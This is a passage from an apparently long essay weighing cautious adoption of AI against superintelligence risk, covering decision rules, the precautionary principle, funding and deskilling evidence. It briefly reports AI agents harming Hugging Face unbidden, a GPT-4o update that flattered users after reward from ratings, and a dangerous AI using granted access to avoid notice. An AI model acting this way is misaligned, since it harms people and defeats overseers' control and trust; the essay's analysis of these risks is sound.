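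Some economists prefer another rule, minimax regret, which also requires no probabilities. The regret of a choice is the gap between its result and the best result possible in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which people must decide whether to add iron acetate to a dying lake. The chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might do nothing, and it will harm animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, then under maximin people should leave the lake alone, because the worst result is −17 if they add the chemical and −12 if they don't. Under minimax regret they should add it, because the regret is 5 for a needless treatment and 7 for a missed rescue. Hansson thinks that leaving the lake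 alone is the precautionary choice. Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret because it gives some weight to benefits that people forgo.

In the AI table, minimax regret favours slow adoption, which has a largest regret of 20, compared with 1,000 for fast adoption. If slow adoption is as catastrophic as fast adoption in the dangerous case, minimax regret favours fast adoption, which has a largest regret of 0, compared with 20 for slow adoption. Unlike maximin, minimax regret gives an answer in both versions, but the answer depends on whether slow adoption reduces the harm in the dangerous case.

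Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a middle way that uses probabilities but lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. A cautious person might, for example, square the probability of doing better by at least a certain amount, so that a 99 percent chance counts as 98 percent and a 50 percent chance as 25 percent. If p in the AI table is 1 percent, the value of fast adoption is −1,000, plus 1,040 weighted at 0.98, plus 60 weighted at about 0.245, which gives 34. Slow adoption comes to about 42, so this person would choose it, whereas expected value favours fast adoption by 59 to 54. The value of p above which slow adoption is the better choice falls from 1.5 to 0.6 percent, a real difference but a small one compared with the spread of current forecasts.

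Buchak argues that people who choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume those others are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She applies this to climate policy, where future people bear the consequences. Her argument gives governments a stronger reason for caution about AI than it gives individuals. It is less useful when the people choosing know what those affected want. For example, a patient with two years to live may want doctors to try nearly anything.

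*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance is a better foundation for precaution than a dislike of unknown odds. If that is right, the severity of the worst outcome justifies caution about superintelligence, and not knowing the probability of that outcome adds little to the case.

### The ruin argument

Taleb and colleagues reject cost-benefit analysis where ruin is possible. They compare ruin to a gambler losing his whole fortune and being unable to return to the table. Risks that each look reasonable when taken can add up to near-certain ruin. People who take a one in 10,000 risk of ruin once will probably be fine, but if they take it 10,000 times, the probability of ruin is 63 percent, and after 50,000 times it is over 99 percent.

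This calculation assumes that the risk stays roughly the same. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the next risk, the total risk could never exceed two in ten thousand. With AI, the risk could also rise as models become more capable. The repetition argument therefore applies quite well to companies that keep building stronger systems, but it applies to a clinic that keeps using the same AI note-taker only if each year of use adds some risk of catastrophe.

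Their other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so the harm is infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

Tiny probabilities of vast harm would then determine every choice. Somebody could claim that a new spreadsheet program has a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity, and nobody could refute the claim with certainty. An infinite harm also makes options impossible to compare. If fast and slow adoption both carry some chance of ruin, both have an expected value of minus infinity, even if ruin is a billion times more likely under one of them. Treating the harm as huge but finite avoids this. If catastrophe is worth −1,000,000 in the table and slow adopters always escape it, the choice changes when the probability of catastrophe is about one in 67,000. That threshold is still very cautious, but the choice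 again depends on how likely catastrophe is.

Taleb and colleagues answer some of these objections. When critics say that nothing is totally safe and that we take risks whenever we cross the road, they reply that nobody crosses blindfolded and that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to everyone else. When critics ask whether we should also take precautions against the Loch Ness monster, since nobody has disproved its existence, they reply that it could only harm people at Loch Ness. That reply doesn't answer the spreadsheet claim, which is about everyone. Their point about track records works better. The earth has survived trillions of small natural variations, so people can treat the risk from scratching their noses as practically zero. Spreadsheets also have a decent track record, but superintelligence has none.

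Most estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are not tiny. Even 0.38 percent is about one in 260. But a single decision to adopt AI changes that chance very little. Regulators often ignore risks below some threshold, a practice known as the *de minimis* principle. If each of a billion users applied this principle to their own share of the risk, they would all ignore their share, even if their combined effect mattered a great deal. It makes more sense to apply the threshold to the risk from a policy that covers everyone.

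Taleb and colleagues would apply their precautionary principle only to harms that can spread through a whole system. They exclude small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident is terrible but local, and include genetically modified crops, because the plants spread and cannot be recalled. By this test, the clinic's note-taker needs only ordinary risk management. A single model running in hospitals, banks and power grids everywhere is more like the fields of near-identical potatoes that failed together in the nineteenth-century famine. Taleb and colleagues recommend adding barriers and variety so that failures stay local. For AI, that would mean worrying more about how many organisations depend on the same model than about how many use AI.

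Their treatment of modified crops also shows how much depends on classifying a harm as ruin. They compare the argument that such crops could prevent famine to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. Once they have decided that ruin is possible, they give hunger little weight against it. Anyone who applies the argument to AI has to be very sure that the adoption in question, and not just superintelligence itself, could cause ruin.

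### What the precautionary principle requires

Governments and campaigners have written several very different versions of the precautionary principle. The most famous is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in 1992. Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998, and the European Commission published a communication on the principle in 2000. Each version has a trigger, a standard of evidence, a remedy and a rule about who has to prove what.

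| | Rio Principle 15 | European Commission | Wingspread statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Possible dangers to the environment or to human, animal or plant health | Threats of harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Full scientific certainty is unnecessary | Scientists have identified a danger but cannot determine the risk well enough | Some causes and effects may remain unproven |
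| Remedy | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Proportionate measures, open to review as evidence improves | People should take precautionary measures after examining the alternatives, including no action |
| Burden of proof | No rule | Decided case by case, and on the producer where a product needs approval in advance | On those who propose the activity |

Buchak distinguishes weak versions, on which uncertainty is no reason to refuse precautions, from strong ones, on which it is a reason to take them. Rio is weak. It rules out lack of proof as a reason for doing nothing, but governments can still decide that a precaution costs too much. Wingspread is much stronger, since any threat of harm can trigger it and the remedy has no cost limit. The Commission, whose version is in between, asks officials to weigh costs and benefits but says that proportionality "cannot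 be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis" (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Taleb and colleagues combine a very narrow trigger, ruin, with a very strong remedy: people should not act without near-certainty that the action is safe.

Premise 3 is stronger than Rio because it recommends restraint rather than merely permitting it, but weaker than Wingspread because it covers only irreversible harms and includes a limit on cost.

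Who bears the burden of proof makes the largest practical difference. A supplier can try to prove that a sepsis tool works by testing it in hospitals, but no supplier can prove that selling an AI note-taker won't contribute to a catastrophe involving a superintelligent machine that doesn't exist. Putting the burden entirely on suppliers would therefore amount to banning the note-taker, however harmless it was. A regulator could sensibly require suppliers to prove their products safe from harms they can test for, but not from harms that nobody can test for.

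The principle also makes more sense for governments than for individuals. Taleb and colleagues accept that whether to risk everything is generally a matter of personal preference, but say that policymakers must protect society as a whole. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023), in *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, also defend it as a principle for politics.

### Does the principle contradict itself?

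The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong versions of the principle, argues in *Precautions & nature* (2008) that precautions always create risks of their own, so the principle bans the same steps it requires. Taken seriously, it ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". For example, a health ministry might be deciding whether to allow an AI system that reads scans. The system may miss tumours, but keeping it out may leave other tumours undetected. Both are threats to health, so under Wingspread the ministry would have to take precautions against each.

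This is a good objection to any version that a modest harm can trigger. It is weaker against a version that covers only catastrophe, because an undetected tumour doesn't end humanity. The objection applies to that version only if restraint could also lead to catastrophe, as in the case where maximin did not settle the choice. Sunstein accepts much of this. According to Druzin and colleagues, he supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should allow a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest measures that achieve it. That is close to premise 3, so Sunstein's view gives little support to people who cite him against all precaution about superintelligence.

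The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a general way to avoid the contradiction. According to an article on his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, every version of the precautionary principle combines a harm, a level of knowledge and a precaution, and the combination must be proportionate. Steel divides proportionality into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version must not recommend against its own precaution. Efficiency means preferring less costly precautions.

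Suppose a government wants to restrict the use of AI whenever scientists can describe a plausible route from that use to catastrophe. Under Steel's consistency requirement, it must also check whether there is an equally plausible route from the restriction to catastrophe. If a ban on AI in vaccine research could leave the country open to an engineered pandemic, the government has to demand stronger evidence or choose a precaution without that danger. On grounds of efficiency, it should then prefer, for example, keeping human staff who could take over from the AI, if that protects people as well as refusing AI would and costs less. Steel's method removes the contradiction, but it doesn't specify how plausible a route has to be, which is what people disagree about most.

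The charge of incoherence also has a more technical form. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proves that the principle conflicts with other conditions that a rational decision rule should meet. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of his stronger theorem:

- **Precaution.** If two options have equally bad fatal outcomes, people should prefer the option whose fatal outcome is less likely, provided that the likelihoods are not negligible and the difference is large enough.
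- **Trade-offs.** If the ordinary outcomes get worse, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome makes up for it exactly.
- **Dominance.** People should not prefer an option to another that does at least as well whatever happens.
- **Ordering.** People can rank all their options without going round in circles.

Peterson proves that nobody can accept all four at once, and he gives up precaution. Boyer-Kassem disputes the premises but not the proof. To illustrate the trade-off condition, suppose there are four equally likely results: +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the expected value by 0.5, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 raises it by 0.5, which offsets the loss. But people who believe in precaution think fatal outcomes are different in kind and ordinary gains cannot make up for them. They reject the trade-off condition from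 the start, so it isn't surprising that their view conflicts with it.

Boyer-Kassem has two more objections. The first is that Peterson's theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, while many people think precaution matters most when nobody has one, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to damage the ozone layer. Superintelligence is a clear case of this. The second is that the theorem's version of precaution counts only the likeliest fatal outcome of each option. Suppose one way of repairing a nuclear plant has a single fatal fault with a 10 percent chance, and another has eight separate fatal faults with a chance of about 4 percent each. Nearly everyone would choose the first repair, since the second has about a 32 percent chance of killing the team. Under Peterson's version they should choose the second, because its likeliest fatal fault has a chance of only about 4 percent.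 Researchers who worry about AI describe many possible routes to disaster, so a rule that counts only the likeliest one is no use for deciding about AI.

Peterson (2017) defended his theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) defended his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*. Boyer-Kassem probably has the stronger case, but rejecting trade-offs means that no ordinary benefit, however large, could justify a noticeable rise in the chance of a fatal outcome. Many people would accept this about human extinction, but hardly anyone accepts it about individual deaths, since patients agree to risky operations every day.

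### When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case?

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner agrees that maximin is a bad general rule, but in 2006 he argued, drawing on John Rawls, that it is reasonable under four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. He thinks these conditions explain why buying insurance is sensible.

**People cannot know the probabilities, or know them only very insecurely.** Superintelligence largely meets this condition, because estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of eighty. But even very insecure knowledge can be enough to act on. Irving, for example, used to be unsure whether the probability was 10 percent or 90 percent. Someone in that position doesn't need maximin to justify caution about building superintelligence, because expected value favours caution across the whole range.

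**People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.** This is the hardest condition to meet. A healthy person with a good income may care little about what AI could add to their life, but someone with an incurable disease cares a great deal. One defence, from the economist Jonathan Aldred, is that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them, and human extinction is a plausible example. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum. One hospital or country can't guarantee that by limiting its own use of AI, because companies elsewhere can still build superintelligence. A ban on development that every country obeyed would come much closer.

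**The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.** Human extinction and a permanent loss of control are unacceptable, but it is less clear whether they would result from adopting AI quickly or from building superintelligence. If they could happen just as easily under slow adoption, this condition gives no reason to adopt AI slowly.

**The outcomes are realistic.** Gardiner wants people to consider only credible threats. The philosopher David Resnik suggests asking whether scientific arguments support a threat, such as coherence with other knowledge or analogy with past cases, and adds that a plausible threat may still be very improbable. The danger from superintelligence passes this test. Well-informed researchers have described mechanisms for it, and in the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents caused harm that their developer didn't foresee. The threat can be credible even though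 some writers think the whole concept of superintelligence is confused. The claim that a clinic's AI note-taker could lead to human extinction would need a separate argument.

So Gardiner's conditions fit decisions about building superintelligence much better than decisions about using the AI that exists now. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single rule captures precaution, pointing instead to the varied precautionary practices in navigation. This view suits AI adoption quite well. A clinic that first tries an AI tool with two doctors and keeps its old system running is being careful without following maximin or any other formula.

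### Does international law already require caution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law. It began in environmental treaties and has since appeared in agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. They argue that AI meets the Rio Declaration's condition for precaution, because many experts take seriously the possibility of irreversible damage and certainty isn't required. They also connect precaution to the right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. This connection would have a practical advantage, because existing human rights courts and committees can hear complaints.

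Some rulings support treating precaution as a duty. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that states must act where evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania*, the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had failed to seriously assess certain industrial risks.

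The argument is weaker where it extends beyond the environment, and Druzin and colleagues include several of the best objections in their footnotes. The World Trade Organization's appeal body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle had yet to be authoritatively formulated outside environmental law. A WTO panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. European Union courts do apply it to health and consumer safety, but their rulings don't bind the United States or China, where the leading AI companies are.

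The argument about the burden of proof is even weaker. Druzin and colleagues want governments to keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their possible harms, including any threat to human existence. They concede that reversing the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach to the two countries' treaty did not reverse the burden.

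The more modest claim that international law leaves states some room to be cautious is easier to defend. In a case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a government may base health policy on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted risky AI products could use similar reasoning if a trading partner complained, although it would still have to obey its other trade commitments. Even if the stronger claim were correct, the duty would mainly be on governments to regulate the companies that develop AI, and a translator or a small firm would have no legal duty to use AI less.

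## Does using today's AI affect how superintelligence turns out?

Slow adoption is worth its drawbacks as a defence against superintelligence only if it sometimes prevents a catastrophe, and premise 4 is meant to show that it can. Whether widespread use makes a bad outcome harder to escape depends mainly on whether people can stop relying on AI, which is a separate question. Widespread use could make a bad outcome more likely only if tools such as a clinic's note-taker or a student's chatbot affected what much more powerful systems can do years later.

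Using today's AI might affect how superintelligence turns out in four ways. Customers' money could pay for more powerful systems, developers could use AI to build AI, agents could gain access to things that a dangerous system would misuse, and users' conversations could become training data.

### Money

Customers now pay the leading AI companies a great deal. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) cites a filing to American regulators in which Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. OpenAI is still private, so its figures mostly reach the public through leaks. Its annualised revenue, which projects a full year from a shorter period, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gupta in *OpenAI's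 annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*. An earlier figure of $70 billion was a mistake. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains that OpenAI had told investors its revenue was up 70 percent, and they added this to an August figure of $40 billion.

Some of this money clearly pays for development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing. Of that spending, $2.38 billion went to serving customers. At least $5.93 billion, by the article's estimate, went to training, research and internal use, or about 36 cents for every dollar customers paid.

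Sceptics reply that investors, not users, pay for the most powerful systems, and that investors care about future demand. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720 to $740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $27 billion, based on figures in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The four companies pay for their data centres largely out of older businesses such as advertising and online shopping, so someone who shops on Amazon helps to fund AI even if they have never used a chatbot. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more than they brought in during the third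 quarter, and that Google's parent company and Meta plan to sell $180 billion of securities between them.

AI companies differ in how much of their spending customers cover. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, so customers covered less than half of its costs. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion of it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so customers had paid for most of its work so far. But it has signed computing contracts worth roughly $800 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the largest of these will cost $103 billion a year on average, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that the company must book much of this capacity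 years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use.

Still, investors base their forecasts of demand partly on what customers do now. When OpenAI's revenue turned out to be $50 billion rather than $70 billion, shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI-related companies fell. In April OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had warned that it might not be able to pay for future computing contracts unless it grew faster, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). If a large share of customers left, the companies would probably build less, though perhaps not for a year or two.

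It is less clear how much safer this would make anyone, because money is only one limit on development. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while demand for its AI, Claude, was growing quickly. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

Ordinary firms that adopt AI contribute to its development mainly by paying to use it, not by building it themselves. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, found no significant link between how deeply a large American company had adopted AI and how much it invested in buildings and equipment. Fewer than half a dozen companies accounted for the very large investments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, about 250 organisations each spend at least $10 million a year with Anthropic. Ten million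 dollars is about what 40,000 people pay in a year for $20-a-month subscriptions.

### AI inside the laboratories

The most direct link is through the people who build AI. If they use it to speed up their research, each model helps produce the next one sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI that speeds up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making the use of AI to improve AI the core of its business plan.

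In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. The two figures are about a year and a half apart, and the companies may count differently. Both also measure the amount of code, not its value or the time engineers spend deciding what to build.

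Anthropic has since published a more relevant measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervised this work. One weakness of the measure is that Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

Even if the 26 percent is right, it doesn't mean that research goes several times faster. Suppose that Claude did its share s instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then speed up by a factor of

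1 / (1 − s)

With s at 0.26, the speedup is about 1.35 times. Claude would have to take over half of the work to double the speed. The true gain could be smaller, because people have to check what Claude does, or larger, if Claude helps with the remaining work or runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

The results so far show no sustained doubling. Since 2024, AI has gone from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it, but the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising at about the same yearly rate. This isn't conclusive, because progress may be getting harder and AI could be preventing a slowdown. But AI's research still has serious weaknesses. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but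 the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This is the strongest link in premise 4, and it could become much stronger within a year or two, but it concerns only a handful of companies. A laboratory that limited AI's role in its own research would be exercising caution in building AI, even though other firms merely use the same tool. A clinic that gave up its AI note-taker would affect this research only by withdrawing its money and data.

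### Access

A chatbot that only produces text can do harm mainly through the people who read its output. An agent such as one of OpenAI's dots can act directly, and the more permissions people give it, the more it can affect if it misbehaves.

In the attack on Hugging Face, however, agents harmed a company that had never given them access. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at breaking in, so the permissions a clinic had granted might make no difference. Permissions matter most for systems that can do serious damage but can't get past good security. They might still help a more powerful system avoid notice, because a payment from a customer's account looks like normal business.

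An individual adopter also has the most control here. Besides requiring a doctor's approval for blood tests, the clinic can cap the agent's spending and deny it access to the payroll. These limits protect the clinic even if no one else adopts them.

### Data

Developers can train models on users' conversations and use their ratings to decide which answers to encourage. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users who rated answers had therefore probably helped make the model worse without intending to.

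That is good evidence that user data can change how a model behaves. There is much less reason to think user data brings superintelligence closer. Developers can train models without users' help, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Many business contracts forbid the developer from training on the customer's data, and consumers can often opt out. This is probably the weakest of the four links. It can also work in the opposite direction, because developers use complaints about bad answers to correct them.

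### Ways that use could help

Using today's AI might also make a good outcome more likely. A hospital could have AI search its software for security holes and fix them before an attacker finds them. If thousands of organisations did this, a dangerous AI would have fewer easy targets. Someone who has watched an AI agent book the wrong flight may also be a better judge of claims about AI than someone who has only read about it, and more inclined to vote for rules. Customers can also threaten to spend their money elsewhere, which people who have never used AI cannot do.

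Money can also pay for safety work. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe. He added that its stronger finances "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. Mowshowitz is less impressed, and concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down much unless the whole industry does. A customer who picks the most careful developer therefore pays for both its safety research and its part in the race.

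Nobody has measured these benefits. Wide use also gives people a reason to oppose limits, since firms that depend on a tool will lobby to keep it. Everyday use may well raise the risk slightly in some ways and lower it slightly in others, and it may be impossible to tell which effect is larger.

### Does one person's restraint matter?

A $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription costs $240 a year. In August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion, according to unnamed people whom Financial Express' *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* cites from Bloomberg. One subscription is therefore

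240 / 40,000,000,000 = 0.000000006

of OpenAI's revenue, or six parts in a billion. At the newer figure of $50 billion, it is slightly less than five. This seems to make restraint pointless.

Philosophers have long argued about this kind of case, usually with meat as the example. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan imagines a butcher who orders 25 more chickens after every 25 he sells. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will do so has a one in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered.

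The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a company buys another $360 million of computing power for research each time its yearly revenue passes another billion dollars. That is 36 cents per dollar of revenue, the same ratio as at Anthropic. A $240 subscription will almost certainly change nothing, but it has about a one in 4 million chance of taking revenue past the next billion and triggering a $360 million purchase. Its expected effect is therefore about $86 of computing power.

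If the harm is human extinction, even a tiny share of the risk can matter. If a year of OpenAI's revenue raised the probability of extinction by one percentage point, a subscriber's proportional share of that increase would be 6 in 100 billion. Across about 8 billion people, that is roughly half an expected death from a single subscription, which would be a very strong reason to cancel. But the one percentage point is invented, and if the true figure were a ten-thousandth as large, the result would be 0.00005 deaths. If OpenAI's revenue lowered the risk instead, the same calculation would be a reason to subscribe. The result depends on how much all users together change the risk, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

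Someone convinced by the argument for cancelling might do more good by keeping the subscription and giving another $240 to a safety organisation. For an organisation that spends $40 million a year, $240 is six millionths of its spending, a share a thousand times larger than the same sum is of OpenAI's revenue.

Mark Budolfson challenges the expected-effect argument in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019). He points out that real supply chains contain a lot of waste and slack, so the chance that one purchase triggers a new order can be far smaller than the average effect of a purchase would suggest. AI companies also have slack. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had available, so when one customer leaves, another can use the freed capacity and the company may lose almost nothing. It also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, based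 on forecasts that losing $240 is very unlikely to change. Kagan could answer that if a million cancellations would change the forecast, some smaller number must be enough. That is true, but it doesn't show that each cancellation has an average chance of being the one that changes it. Budolfson is probably right about a company that is short of capacity, and Kagan's argument is stronger when demand is weak.

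Julia Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) offers another reason to act. She argues that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it, as long as the result might not happen because too few people act that way. On her view, a person who cancels could be helping to slow AI without being decisive. This is a reason to join a campaign that might succeed, but a much weaker reason to cancel alone and tell nobody.

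All of this concerns people who pay, and according to PYMNTS only 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users do. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether leaving the free version would hurt OpenAI at all, since it would save the company computing costs. OpenAI does earn money from free users through advertising, which brings in about $2 billion a year as of this autumn. If all of that came from free users, it would be less than $2 each a year. Whether a typical free user costs more than that to serve isn't public, so OpenAI might be better off financially when one quits.

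### What happened when people refused together

The largest organised refusal to use AI so far is QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to stop using ChatGPT. It began in early 2026, and its motives had little to do with superintelligence. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that the campaign objected to donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to the American immigration enforcement agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applications. About 17,000 people had signed pledges at that stage.

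At the end of February OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon, which had clashed with Anthropic over military uses of AI. US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 percent in a single day, according to data from the market-research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Deletions were 413 percent higher than a year earlier in March and 132 percent higher in April. The boycott campaign QuitGPT claimed 1.5 million participants at the start of March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*) and later 2.5 million. The larger number includes people who only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time.

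The campaign embarrassed OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the Pentagon deal "opportunistic and sloppy". But it doesn't seem to have slowed the company's growth much. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $25 billion at the end of February, according to The News International's *OpenAI annualized revenue hits $25 billion milestone amid global adoption surge*, and about $50 billion by September. Even if all 2.5 million participants had cancelled $240-a-year subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, which its average growth between February and September would have replaced in about five days. Revenue might have grown faster still without the boycott.

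Much of the money that left OpenAI went to Anthropic, another developer of advanced AI. Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that the company's paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. This shift was a success for people who objected to the Pentagon deal, but not for anyone hoping to slow the development of superintelligence.

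The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, has argued that boycotts such as the one against Nestlé in 1977 worked because they were narrow and easy. QuitGPT was both, since people could switch to a similar product in minutes. To join a boycott meant to slow AI as a whole, people would have to give up every such product, including the ones their employers provide, which is neither narrow nor easy. Large buyers are a more promising place to start. If the 250 or so organisations that each pay Anthropic at least $10 million a year made their contracts depend on outside safety checks, the company would risk losing at least $2.5 billion a year by refusing, about four times what QuitGPT could have cost OpenAI in total.

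## Can people and institutions that rely on AI go back?

If everyone could stop using AI as soon as it proved dangerous, adopting it early would risk little. A clinic could use its AI note-taker while it was safe and then go back to typing. Suppose, in the invented table of fast and slow adoption, that there is a 5 percent chance that AI is dangerous and that fast adopters who withdraw in time end up with 0, as slow adopters do. Fast adoption is then the better bet if they withdraw in time in more than about 72 percent of the dangerous cases.

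People might need to switch off a dangerous AI system that runs something they depend on, or to support a ban on AI development even if it disrupted the tools they use. Both are much harder for a country whose hospitals can't work without AI. Giving up today's AI wouldn't, however, stop a superintelligence that some laboratory had already built. People might be unable to go back because they have lost the necessary skills, because their organisations have changed too much, or because they no longer have the power to decide.

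### Lost skills

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors carried out these 1,443 examinations. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the system was introduced and 22.4 percent after.

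The fall is worrying, but the study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the season might explain part of it. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell at every centre, though by very different amounts, and that the researchers didn't think doctors should avoid AI.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a more reassuring result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, which wasn't a statistically significant rise either.

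Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss of skill may have been temporary, because they were still using AI with other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If they are right, people who rely on AI may be able to go back. But the experienced Norwegians had found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose any skill. The results for the less experienced doctors are also uncertain, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

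Experts who lose a skill can often regain it through practice, but people who learned their work with AI may never have had the skill. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI tutors with nearly a thousand high school students practising mathematics. Students with a tutor similar to ordinary ChatGPT did 48 percent better during practice than students without AI, but 17 percent worse after losing access. A second tutor, designed to protect learning, improved practice results by 127 percent and largely avoided the later harm. This difference suggests that the harm depends heavily on how a tool is designed. The students might also have caught up after a few weeks of ordinary lessons.

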